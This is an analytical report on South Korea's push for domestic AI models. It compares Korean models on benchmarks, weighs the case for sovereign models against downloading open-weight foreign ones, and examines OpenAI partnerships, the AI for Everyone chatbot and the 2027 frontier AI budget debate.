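Results on other tests weaken the suspicion that Motif's lead came only from preparing for the index. On Briefcase, a test of office work that was not in the August index, Motif 3 has a rating of 992 (Opper's *Motif 3*) and K-EXAONE 2.0 has 651 (Opper's *K-EXAONE 2.0*). The ratings work like chess ratings, so a gap this wide means Motif's model should win about seven of every eight direct comparisons with LG's.

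### Korean tests and everyday use

Because the index is in English, it can't show which model is best for a Korean lawyer or student. The three surviving teams' own reports include Korean tests, and all three give results for KMMLU-Pro, which consists of questions from Korean professional licensing exams, and CLIcK, which tests knowledge of the language and culture. A.X K2 scores 80.5 on KMMLU-Pro and 91.6 on CLIcK, Solar Open 2 scores 78.4 and 90.7, and K-EXAONE 2.0 scores 69.1 and 84.2. Where two of the reports test the same foreign model, their figures differ by at most a point, so it is fair to compare scores across reports.

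SK Telecom reports that A.X K2 leads on both tests, which is true of the models in its table. The table includes V4 Flash, the smaller version of DeepSeek's current model, but not the larger V4 Pro. LG tested V4 Pro, which scored 80.5 and 91.6, the same as A.X K2. LG's model trails all three Chinese models in LG's table on both tests. Models built in Korea are evidently not always better at Korean, and the training data may be part of the reason, since more than 80 percent of Solar Open 2's training mixture is English.

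Upstage reports that its Solar model has the highest average score on nine Korean tests, at 85.4, compared with 84.9 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 80.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini. Three of the tests are Upstage's own, and without them Solar's lead over GPT-5.4 mini shrinks from 4.6 points to about one. On the Korean law test, Solar scores 75.5 and GPT-5.4 mini scores 75.3. GPT-5.4 mini is also a small, cheap model, so these results give little indication of how Solar would compare with OpenAI's best.

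Upstage has better evidence for the cultural argument in a blind comparison of answers on 835 turns of Korean conversation. Solar Open 2 won 44.1 percent and DeepSeek V4 Flash won 26.6 percent, with the rest tied. The margins were widest on honesty, safety and the handling of disputed Korean issues, where a fluent model can still take a foreign point of view. The two models were even on usability. Upstage ran the comparison itself, against one Chinese model, and an independent repeat with ChatGPT would be stronger evidence than another exam score.

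Exam questions also test knowledge of Korean facts and the ability to apply them together, so a wrong answer doesn't show which one a model lacks. *KLEAR* (2026) tries to separate the two by asking 287 questions first on their own and then with relevant facts supplied. The distinction matters to businesses because they can give a model their documents but can't easily teach it to reason.

For everyday use, A.X K2's clearest weakness is in tasks that take many steps. It solves hard competition mathematics better than any of the Chinese models in SK Telecom's table, but it completes 36.0 percent of the tasks in a test of working at a computer's command line, compared with 65.9 percent for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. When allowed up to ten web searches, it finds 9.3 percent of the answers in a browsing test, compared with 29.1 percent for GLM-5.1, another Chinese model. SK Telecom acknowledges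 the gap and says it did only limited training for agents. The weakness matters because Koreans are among the heaviest users of OpenAI's agent Dots.

### The case for building at home

The most urgent argument is that someone else can cut off access to a foreign model. Kan and colleagues write that the US government temporarily banned Anthropic's Fable 5 in 2026, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra were similarly delayed. They expect access to become more restricted, and think it plausible that OpenAI and Anthropic will one day stop offering their most capable models through an API. They argue that a country can fully protect itself only by training its own model and running it on its own processors.

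Korean models offer more protection against the ban than against the delays. If a service people already use disappears, a Korean model could take over some of the work, though at lower quality. If Washington holds back the newest model, a Korean one offers little help, because none is close to the frontier. This protection also depends on Nvidia, whose processors trained A.X K2, and Kan and colleagues say that Korean chip designers remain well behind. But a chip embargo would be less sudden than the loss of an API, which can stop in an afternoon. Processors already in Korean data centres would keep working, so Korea would have years to adjust.

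Korean models also depend on foreign sources for training data. SK Telecom took most of A.X K2's English web text from a collection that Nvidia publishes, and generated some of its training data with both its own models and "stronger open-source models". The contest rule covers weights but not this kind of dependence. The dependence matters little for a finished model, which no longer needs the data, but the next model would be harder to build if the outside sources became unavailable.

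Sensitive data is a good reason to run a model on one's own machines but a weaker reason to insist on a Korean one, because a hospital or ministry can run any open-weight model without sending records abroad. It can also keep the same version for as long as it likes, whereas a company can change a hosted model at any time. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) gives this as a reason for including K-EXAONE in a study alongside Google's Gemini. The practical obstacle is hardware. LG's instructions for K-EXAONE 2.0 use 16 Nvidia H200 processors.

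A downloaded foreign model might still behave badly on Korean matters. LG reports that its own model scored 89.5 on ROK-Fortress, a safety test, compared with 86.1 for Qwen3.5 and 47.6 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The gap between the two Chinese models is much larger than the gap between Qwen3.5 and LG's model, which suggests that buyers should test each model rather than judge it by its country of origin.

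Bargaining power is harder to measure. A company that can switch to a Korean model for routine work is in a better position to negotiate when OpenAI raises its prices, but it has much the same advantage if it can switch to a free Chinese model or another American supplier. Samsung SDS, which is planning data centres with OpenAI, also agreed in July to sell and support Anthropic's Claude in Korea. Competition among foreign companies probably helps Korean buyers more at the moment than the domestic models do.

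The best-supported argument for developing models in Korea is that it trains staff. People learn to train large models by doing it, and Korea now has at least four teams that have trained models of 250 billion parameters or more. Their skills will still be useful when better models appear, but they can take those skills abroad. Kan and colleagues warn that Motif may have to move abroad to find money and processors now that the state has stopped supporting it, which would waste much of what the contest achieved.

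### The case against, and the open-weight alternative

The estimated cost of training A.X K2 weakens the objection that building Korean models is too expensive. SK Telecom planned to train it on 512 of Nvidia's B200 processors for about 70 days, which would cost roughly 8 billion won at the ministry's estimated rental price, excluding staff, data and experiments. But that estimate is for a model that scores 35. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the cabinet in August that Korean models had 300 to 750 billion parameters while the foreign frontier models had several trillion, and that catching up would take more processors and data.

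The frontier will also move in the meantime. Artificial Analysis (2026) wrote in July that launches over eight days had changed the trade-off between a model's ability and its cost. The Korea Times (2026) reported in January that LG's first K-EXAONE model had scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's index and ranked seventh in the world among open-weight models. Artificial Analysis has since made the index harder, and by August the same model scored 22. Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, scored 31, then 7.6 on a later version of the index that replaces several older exams with long tasks for agents. Neither model got worse, but customers expect more as the tests get harder.

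The Korean developers also need to attract users. ChatGPT has a large lead over the Korean assistants, but this doesn't show that people prefer its models, since someone may open ChatGPT for its agent or its pictures. The contest's user panels don't show which models people prefer either, because they compared Korean models only with one another. Businesses seem slow to adopt the Korean models. The page for K-EXAONE 2.0 on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, showed 3,334 downloads in a month, and Opper, a service that connects companies to many models, offers neither K-EXAONE 2.0 nor Motif 3. One download can serve thousands of people, so the figure may understate use, but it is low for a model meant to serve a country. Upstage's plan for Daum addresses this problem, because people would use Solar there without having to choose it.

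The strongest objection is that Korea could get most of the protection by downloading a foreign model. DeepSeek V4 Flash is smaller than Motif 3, and its July 31 version scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, higher than any Korean model. It costs $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and the programmer Simon Willison thinks it may be the best value of any current model.

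Kan and colleagues reply that open models may not stay open or cheap. Any company that earns more than 20 million dollars a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot to offer Kimi K3. Moonshot also launched K3 at about 12 dollars per million tokens, close to the price of Anthropic's mid-range models, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). And a developer that publishes its model's weights this year may not publish the next model's, which would leave its users with an ageing model.

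The licence would affect a large Korean cloud company more than a hospital running the model for its own staff, and a developer can't take back weights that people have already downloaded. So the open-weight hedge works for now, and for many Korean users it works better than the domestic models. But it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away their best models. If they stopped, Korea would need people who could improve the last open model or train a replacement, and it could not assemble such teams quickly.

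## How the government pursues partnership and independence together

The South Korean government is trying to get access to the best American AI while paying Korean companies to develop their own. OpenAI has publicly encouraged it to do both since October 23, 2025, when the company published an economic plan for Korea. OpenAI had signed its agreements with Samsung, SK and the science ministry three weeks earlier.

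### OpenAI's blueprint

OpenAI's *AI in South Korea* (2025) recommends what the company calls a dual-track strategy, in which Korea would develop its own foundation models, data, infrastructure and GPU supply while also working with frontier developers such as OpenAI. Korea would use its own technology in areas tied to national security and bring in foreign partners where they could make a difference quickly. OpenAI proposes starting with small and medium-sized businesses, healthcare and education.

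OpenAI asks the government for incentives for small firms to adopt generative AI, subsidies for rural schools' networks and AI hardware, and training for hospital staff on frontier models. It suggests that local governments sign education agreements with frontier developers, and that pilot schools let pupils use an AI assistant freely. It also asks the government to digitise non-sensitive public data, clarify the rules on consent and data sharing, and align its legal definitions with other countries'.

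Much of this would bring OpenAI customers, and the state would pay part of the cost. One of the blueprint's examples is California State University, where OpenAI supplies a version of ChatGPT to 460,000 students and more than 63,000 staff. The proposed division of work also suits OpenAI, because small firms, hospitals and schools have far more potential users than the security services, which it would leave to Korean models.

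OpenAI argues that the two tracks help each other because Korean organisations would learn from frontier developers how to test, release and monitor large AI systems. That is plausible for the people who run such services, but the blueprint's foreign examples are mostly customers, such as a Kenyan healthcare provider whose clinicians made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors with an AI tool. None shows a country's own model developers improving because local businesses used a foreign model. OpenAI warns Korea about overdependence, but its main safeguard, starting with a few sectors and expanding gradually, would not make it easier for a hospital to change supplier later.

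In September 2026, a reporter suggested to Kim Kyoung-hoon, the head of OpenAI Korea, that state-funded models could become competitors. Kim repeated that Korea needs domestic models and added that the market would grow beyond what OpenAI itself imagines, as 안 reported. If the market does grow that much, a Korean model could succeed without taking customers from OpenAI. This is more plausible for businesses, which can use several models for different jobs, than for people who open one assistant out of habit.

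### Access to OpenAI's cybersecurity models

In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company did not release it to the public. Anthropic let selected organisations use it for defence through its Glasswing programme. Korean officials held talks with Anthropic in May, but Korea's access had stalled by the end of the month, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *OpenAI to expand Daybreak cybersecurity initiative to Korea*. The newspaper cites reports that the US government has considerable influence over who may join.

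OpenAI was more forthcoming. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, met Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung in Seoul on May 26. The next day, Kwon presented OpenAI's plan to open Government Trusted Access for Cyber to Korea. Korea and Japan were to join the United States and Canada in the programme, which gives government agencies OpenAI's latest high-performance models. The Korea Internet & Security Agency (KISA) would oversee Korea's participation. The science ministry hoped to use the partnership to build ties between OpenAI and Korea's new AI Safety Institute.

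Kwon said in May that access for Korean officials was "pretty close" to final. In September, Kim said that OpenAI was still working to provide its most advanced models to the government quickly and was cooperating with KISA, but did not say which models officials could already use. The arrangement offers Korea more capable models than any Korean developer can currently supply. But OpenAI can withdraw access, and the reports about Glasswing suggest that the US government might also have a say in whether Korea keeps it.

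Mythos also strengthened the case for a more capable Korean model. Ryu said in October the government and Korean companies agreed that the competition had entered a completely different phase since April. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon cited cybersecurity threats as one reason for adding a frontier AI programme to the existing contest. The government developed the two policies at the same time. Opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha has said the ministry sent finance officials a draft budget on May 29, three days after Ryu met Kwon, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*.

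### AI for Everyone

The government also wants ordinary people to use Korean models. Under a programme called AI for Everyone, it will fund a general chatbot and specialised agents, including some for public services. On August 28, 2026, the ministry chose three consortia to run the programme, led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT. Kakao already offers ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk, and SK Telecom is planning a data centre with OpenAI.

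The 2027 budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for the service. 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* quotes a ministry official, Kong Jin-ho, as saying this would cover the rent of about 2,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs, enough for 10 million users a day. At the price the ministry estimated for the contest teams, renting that many for a year would cost about 160 billion won, leaving 90 billion for everything else. Each GPU would serve about 5,000 people a day, which seems feasible for short questions but less so for agents that work on a task for an hour.

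The 10 million figure is a capacity, and filling it will be harder than paying for it. SK Telecom's assistant has been losing users while ChatGPT grows. Kakao can put a new service in front of nearly every Korean, but it would be one more assistant in an app that already has ChatGPT and will soon have Kakao's own. Both companies can work with both OpenAI and the state, so they can promote whichever service their users prefer, which makes them low-risk but not especially committed partners for the government.

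### Why the ministry wants a second programme

The frontier AI programme is the government's much larger attempt at independence. Critics of the national model project had complained that it took too long to pick winners and spread GPUs over too many companies at the start. Ryu said the ministry asked companies and experts whether giving each team more GPUs would be enough to catch up, and they told it to concentrate the resources instead, according to 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. The contestants had an interest in this answer, since one of them could receive the money. Even so, a team with 1,000 GPUs seems unlikely to catch up with developers that use many times more.

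The ministry first considered giving the frontier work to the contest's two winners. Bae told parliament on October 23 that officials dropped this plan because the winners would have gone from about 1,000 GPUs each to more than 10,000, and the ministry expected accusations of favouritism. It decided to hold a separate competition open to other companies, including startups, and to buy shares instead of giving grants.

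A company that receives a grant keeps whatever it earns from the result. With equity, the state owns part of the company and can share any profits with the public. Ryu gave this as the reason for the change, according to *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The ministry has not decided whether to set up a special purpose company, one created only for this project. Because the state would be investing, the Korea Development Bank, a state-owned lender, must review the finances first.

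Private investors would have to match the state's money. Ryu spoke of about 5 trillion won from the government and a corresponding amount from companies. Park put the private share at 11 trillion won, 16 trillion in total, and asked whether the government would pressure companies to contribute. Foreign investors could make the sum easier to raise, but they might want a say in how the company uses or licenses its model. Ryu said in October that the ministry had not yet seriously considered whether to allow foreign investment. The decision will affect how far the result counts as sovereign AI, and companies need to know it before they can put together a bid.

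### What the money buys

The budget proposal has three parts.

| Item | Budget (trillion won) | Quantity | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Vera Rubin-class GPUs | 3.85 | 10,000 | 385 million won |
| Training data | 0.8 | About 1 trillion tokens | 0.8 won |
| Training specialists | 0.025 | – | – |
| Total | 4.675 | | |

Each new GPU would cost 385 million won (about 285,000 dollars), nearly as much as renting a B200 for five years at the ministry's estimated price. The purchase price presumably includes servers, networking and other equipment. The 10,000 GPUs would be ten times as many as each contest team gets, and would provide more than ten times the computing power because Vera Rubin is a newer generation than the B200. According to OpenAI's blueprint, about 400,000 Nvidia GPUs are planned for its American Stargate project, 40 times as many.

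The ministry would also pay a high price for the data, about 800,000 won per million tokens. That is roughly 2,000 times what DeepSeek charges for the same amount of text from its V4 Flash model. The price makes sense only if the ministry is buying material that developers can't easily collect or generate, such as licensed archives or work by experts.

More than four-fifths of the money would go on hardware built around Nvidia's chips. Even if the programme succeeds, Korea will still need an American supplier for the next model. The same budget proposal allocated a combined 796 billion won to Korean AI chips, data-centre technology, and AI for robots and other machines, about a fifth of the amount for Nvidia-class GPUs.

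Ryu said that matching American companies with enormous capital would be unrealistic, but that with the private contribution Korea could aim to come close to the best Chinese open models. ETNews, a technology newspaper, reported the more ambitious aim of surpassing the open models of Moonshot and Alibaba. Even Ryu's goal would require a large improvement, because the best Korean model was 13 points behind Moonshot's Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index in August. The Chinese developers will also release new models before the Korean one is ready.

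### The budget vote and the timetable

Parliament passed the 2027 budget on December 2, 2026. It gives the ministry 9.4 trillion won for AI, including 4.6 trillion for GPUs, data infrastructure and specialists to begin work on a top-level Korean model, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*. The 4.6 trillion is almost certainly the same money that officials had called 4.7 trillion. The proposal's three parts add up to 4.675 trillion, which rounds to 4.7 but becomes 4.6 if cut off after the first decimal. Park was already using the lower figure in October, and the total for AI did not change between the proposal and the vote.

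The programme's money comes from the new Future Response Fund, which the government is creating with extra revenue from the memory-chip boom, according to 손 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 박홍근 “반도체 호황 재원, 청년·성장동력에 투자*. Foreign AI companies' demand for Korean memory is therefore helping to pay for a Korean alternative to their models. The fund can also make loans, and the ministry can use it to buy shares.

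Ryu planned to invite applications as soon as the budget passed, choose where to invest as early as February 2027 and start development quickly. The Korea Times gives March as the starting date. No call for applicants seems to have appeared by December 5, three days after the vote.

The timetable overlaps with the existing contest, whose final evaluation is due in mid-February. An expert who had judged the contest said in *정부, 4.7조 '프론티어 AI' 12월 공모…내년 2월 출자 대상 뽑는다* (이, 2026) that companies were bound to be confused by a new programme that opened before the old one had finished. The ministry intends to use the contest's results when choosing where to invest, but LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage may have to prepare a bid worth trillions of won while finishing the models they must submit by the end of January.

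Winning the contest will not guarantee a place in the frontier programme. The two winners can apply for it or focus on models for particular industries, and the ministry still plans to give each of them 1,000 GPUs through 2027. Ryu is considering giving them some priority but does not want this to distort how the ministry distributes the larger sum.

### Objections to the two-track plan

Lee Seong-yeob, a professor of technology management at Korea University, doubts that the government needs both programmes. The professor told Lee Gyu-lee of The Korea Times that once a Korean frontier model exists, companies and public institutions will probably use it instead of the contest's models. Bae had already defended keeping both in a September 29 Facebook post, quoted by Nam, arguing that industry does not need a huge frontier model for everything and that cost, speed, security and specialisation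 also matter.

Bae is right that a factory inspecting parts has little use for the world's most capable model. But the contest has not produced many small, specialised models. For the contest's models to do the everyday work, LG and SK Telecom will have to make much cheaper versions of their very large ones. Upstage will have less to do because its model is far smaller.

Choi Kyoung-jin, who directs an AI policy centre at Gachon University, wants the ministry to define the new programme's goal and say how long it should take. Choi notes that the contest was also an attempt to build a frontier model by the standards of its time, and recommends upgrading existing models and not paying twice for the same datasets. The ministry partly accepts the first criticism. Ryu called the old target of 95 percent of the frontier vague and said officials were working with experts on a more concrete one.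 Until they set it, nobody can judge whether 4.7 trillion won is the right amount.

The independent lawmaker Han Dong-hoon attacked the ministry's explanation that the world had changed. Han wrote that American and Chinese AI had already been advancing when the contest began, and that Korea had lacked a strategy. The contest's target supports his point about foreign progress. It compared Korean models with foreign ones released in the previous six months, so its designers evidently knew that the leading models would keep improving. They may not have foreseen how much it would cost to keep up, which is a better defence of the change than the ministry's.

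Park's objections concern how the ministry made the decision. At a hearing on October 6, Park demanded records showing who had decided on the programme and where. According to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 부총리 "4.6조 프론티어 AI, 내가 발제…청와대·재정당국과 논의*, Bae, the minister, said he had proposed it himself and discussed it with the presidential office and finance officials, and that some minutes had not been written up. At the second hearing, Bae said the ministry had handed over every official record. Finance officials opposed releasing the draft budget because there was no precedent for doing so, but Park's office could read it in person.

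Bae's answer confirms much of Park's complaint, since parliament was considering a multi-trillion-won investment without a full record of how it came about. Lawmakers had raised a broader concern in August. *100조 미래대응기금 '쌈짓돈' 우려…여야 한목소리 “국회 통제 필요* (박, 2026) reports that members of both main parties wanted more parliamentary control over the Future Response Fund, which the opposition feared the government would spend as it pleased.

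Park warned of favouritism, arguing that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could give whoever controlled it a monopoly. Bae replied that the open competition and the switch to equity were meant to prevent that. These measures do give companies outside the contest a chance, and the public a share of any profit. But the programme is meant to concentrate resources, so the winner will have an enormous advantage over every other Korean developer even if the ministry chooses fairly.

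It is also unclear why companies would want to invest. 유 (2026) complained in *4.7조 쏟는 프론티어 AI, 청사진은 아직···기업 참여 유인 어디에* that in mid-October the ministry had still not explained the selection criteria or the form of support. If the programme meets Ryu's goal, its investors will own a model nearly as good as ones that Chinese companies let people download. To make a profit, they will need customers with a reason to pay for a Korean one.

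### The state as a customer

The most obvious such customer is the government. The day after the budget passed, Ko Byoung-chul, a professor of computer engineering at Keimyung University, called on the state to be the first buyer of Korean AI. *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요* (김, 2026) reports his argument that many capable startups can't win customers because they have no earlier sales to point to, and that a contract with a public agency would give them a first sale. Ko also wants the state to buy commercial services rather than develop its own public chatbots, which could take business from private companies.

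AI for Everyone follows this advice only in part. Private companies will run the service, but a subsidised chatbot from Kakao or a phone company could still hurt a startup that sells something similar. Ko and others worry that large firms will get most of the new money. Ko proposes publishing the GPU allocation rules early and reserving some GPUs for smaller companies and university laboratories. Reserving them would be difficult to combine with the frontier programme, which needs its 10,000 GPUs in one place.

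Government purchases could help the Korean models more than another round of training, because few businesses seem to use the existing ones. But some public employees would work with weaker tools, and developers with a guaranteed buyer might be less eager to improve their models. An agency could limit both problems by testing Korean services on its own work and buying them where they are good enough.

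The two policies are most likely to conflict over support for small businesses. Chae Hyo-geun, vice-chair of the Korea IT Service Industry Association, wants the government to help small firms use existing AI services, since few can afford to build and run their own systems. OpenAI asked for something very similar in its blueprint. If small firms could spend a subsidy on any service, much of the money would probably go to ChatGPT, which already has by far the most users. If the government limited it to Korean services, domestic developers would get the customers they need, but a small exporter would have to do without the best tools or pay for them itself.
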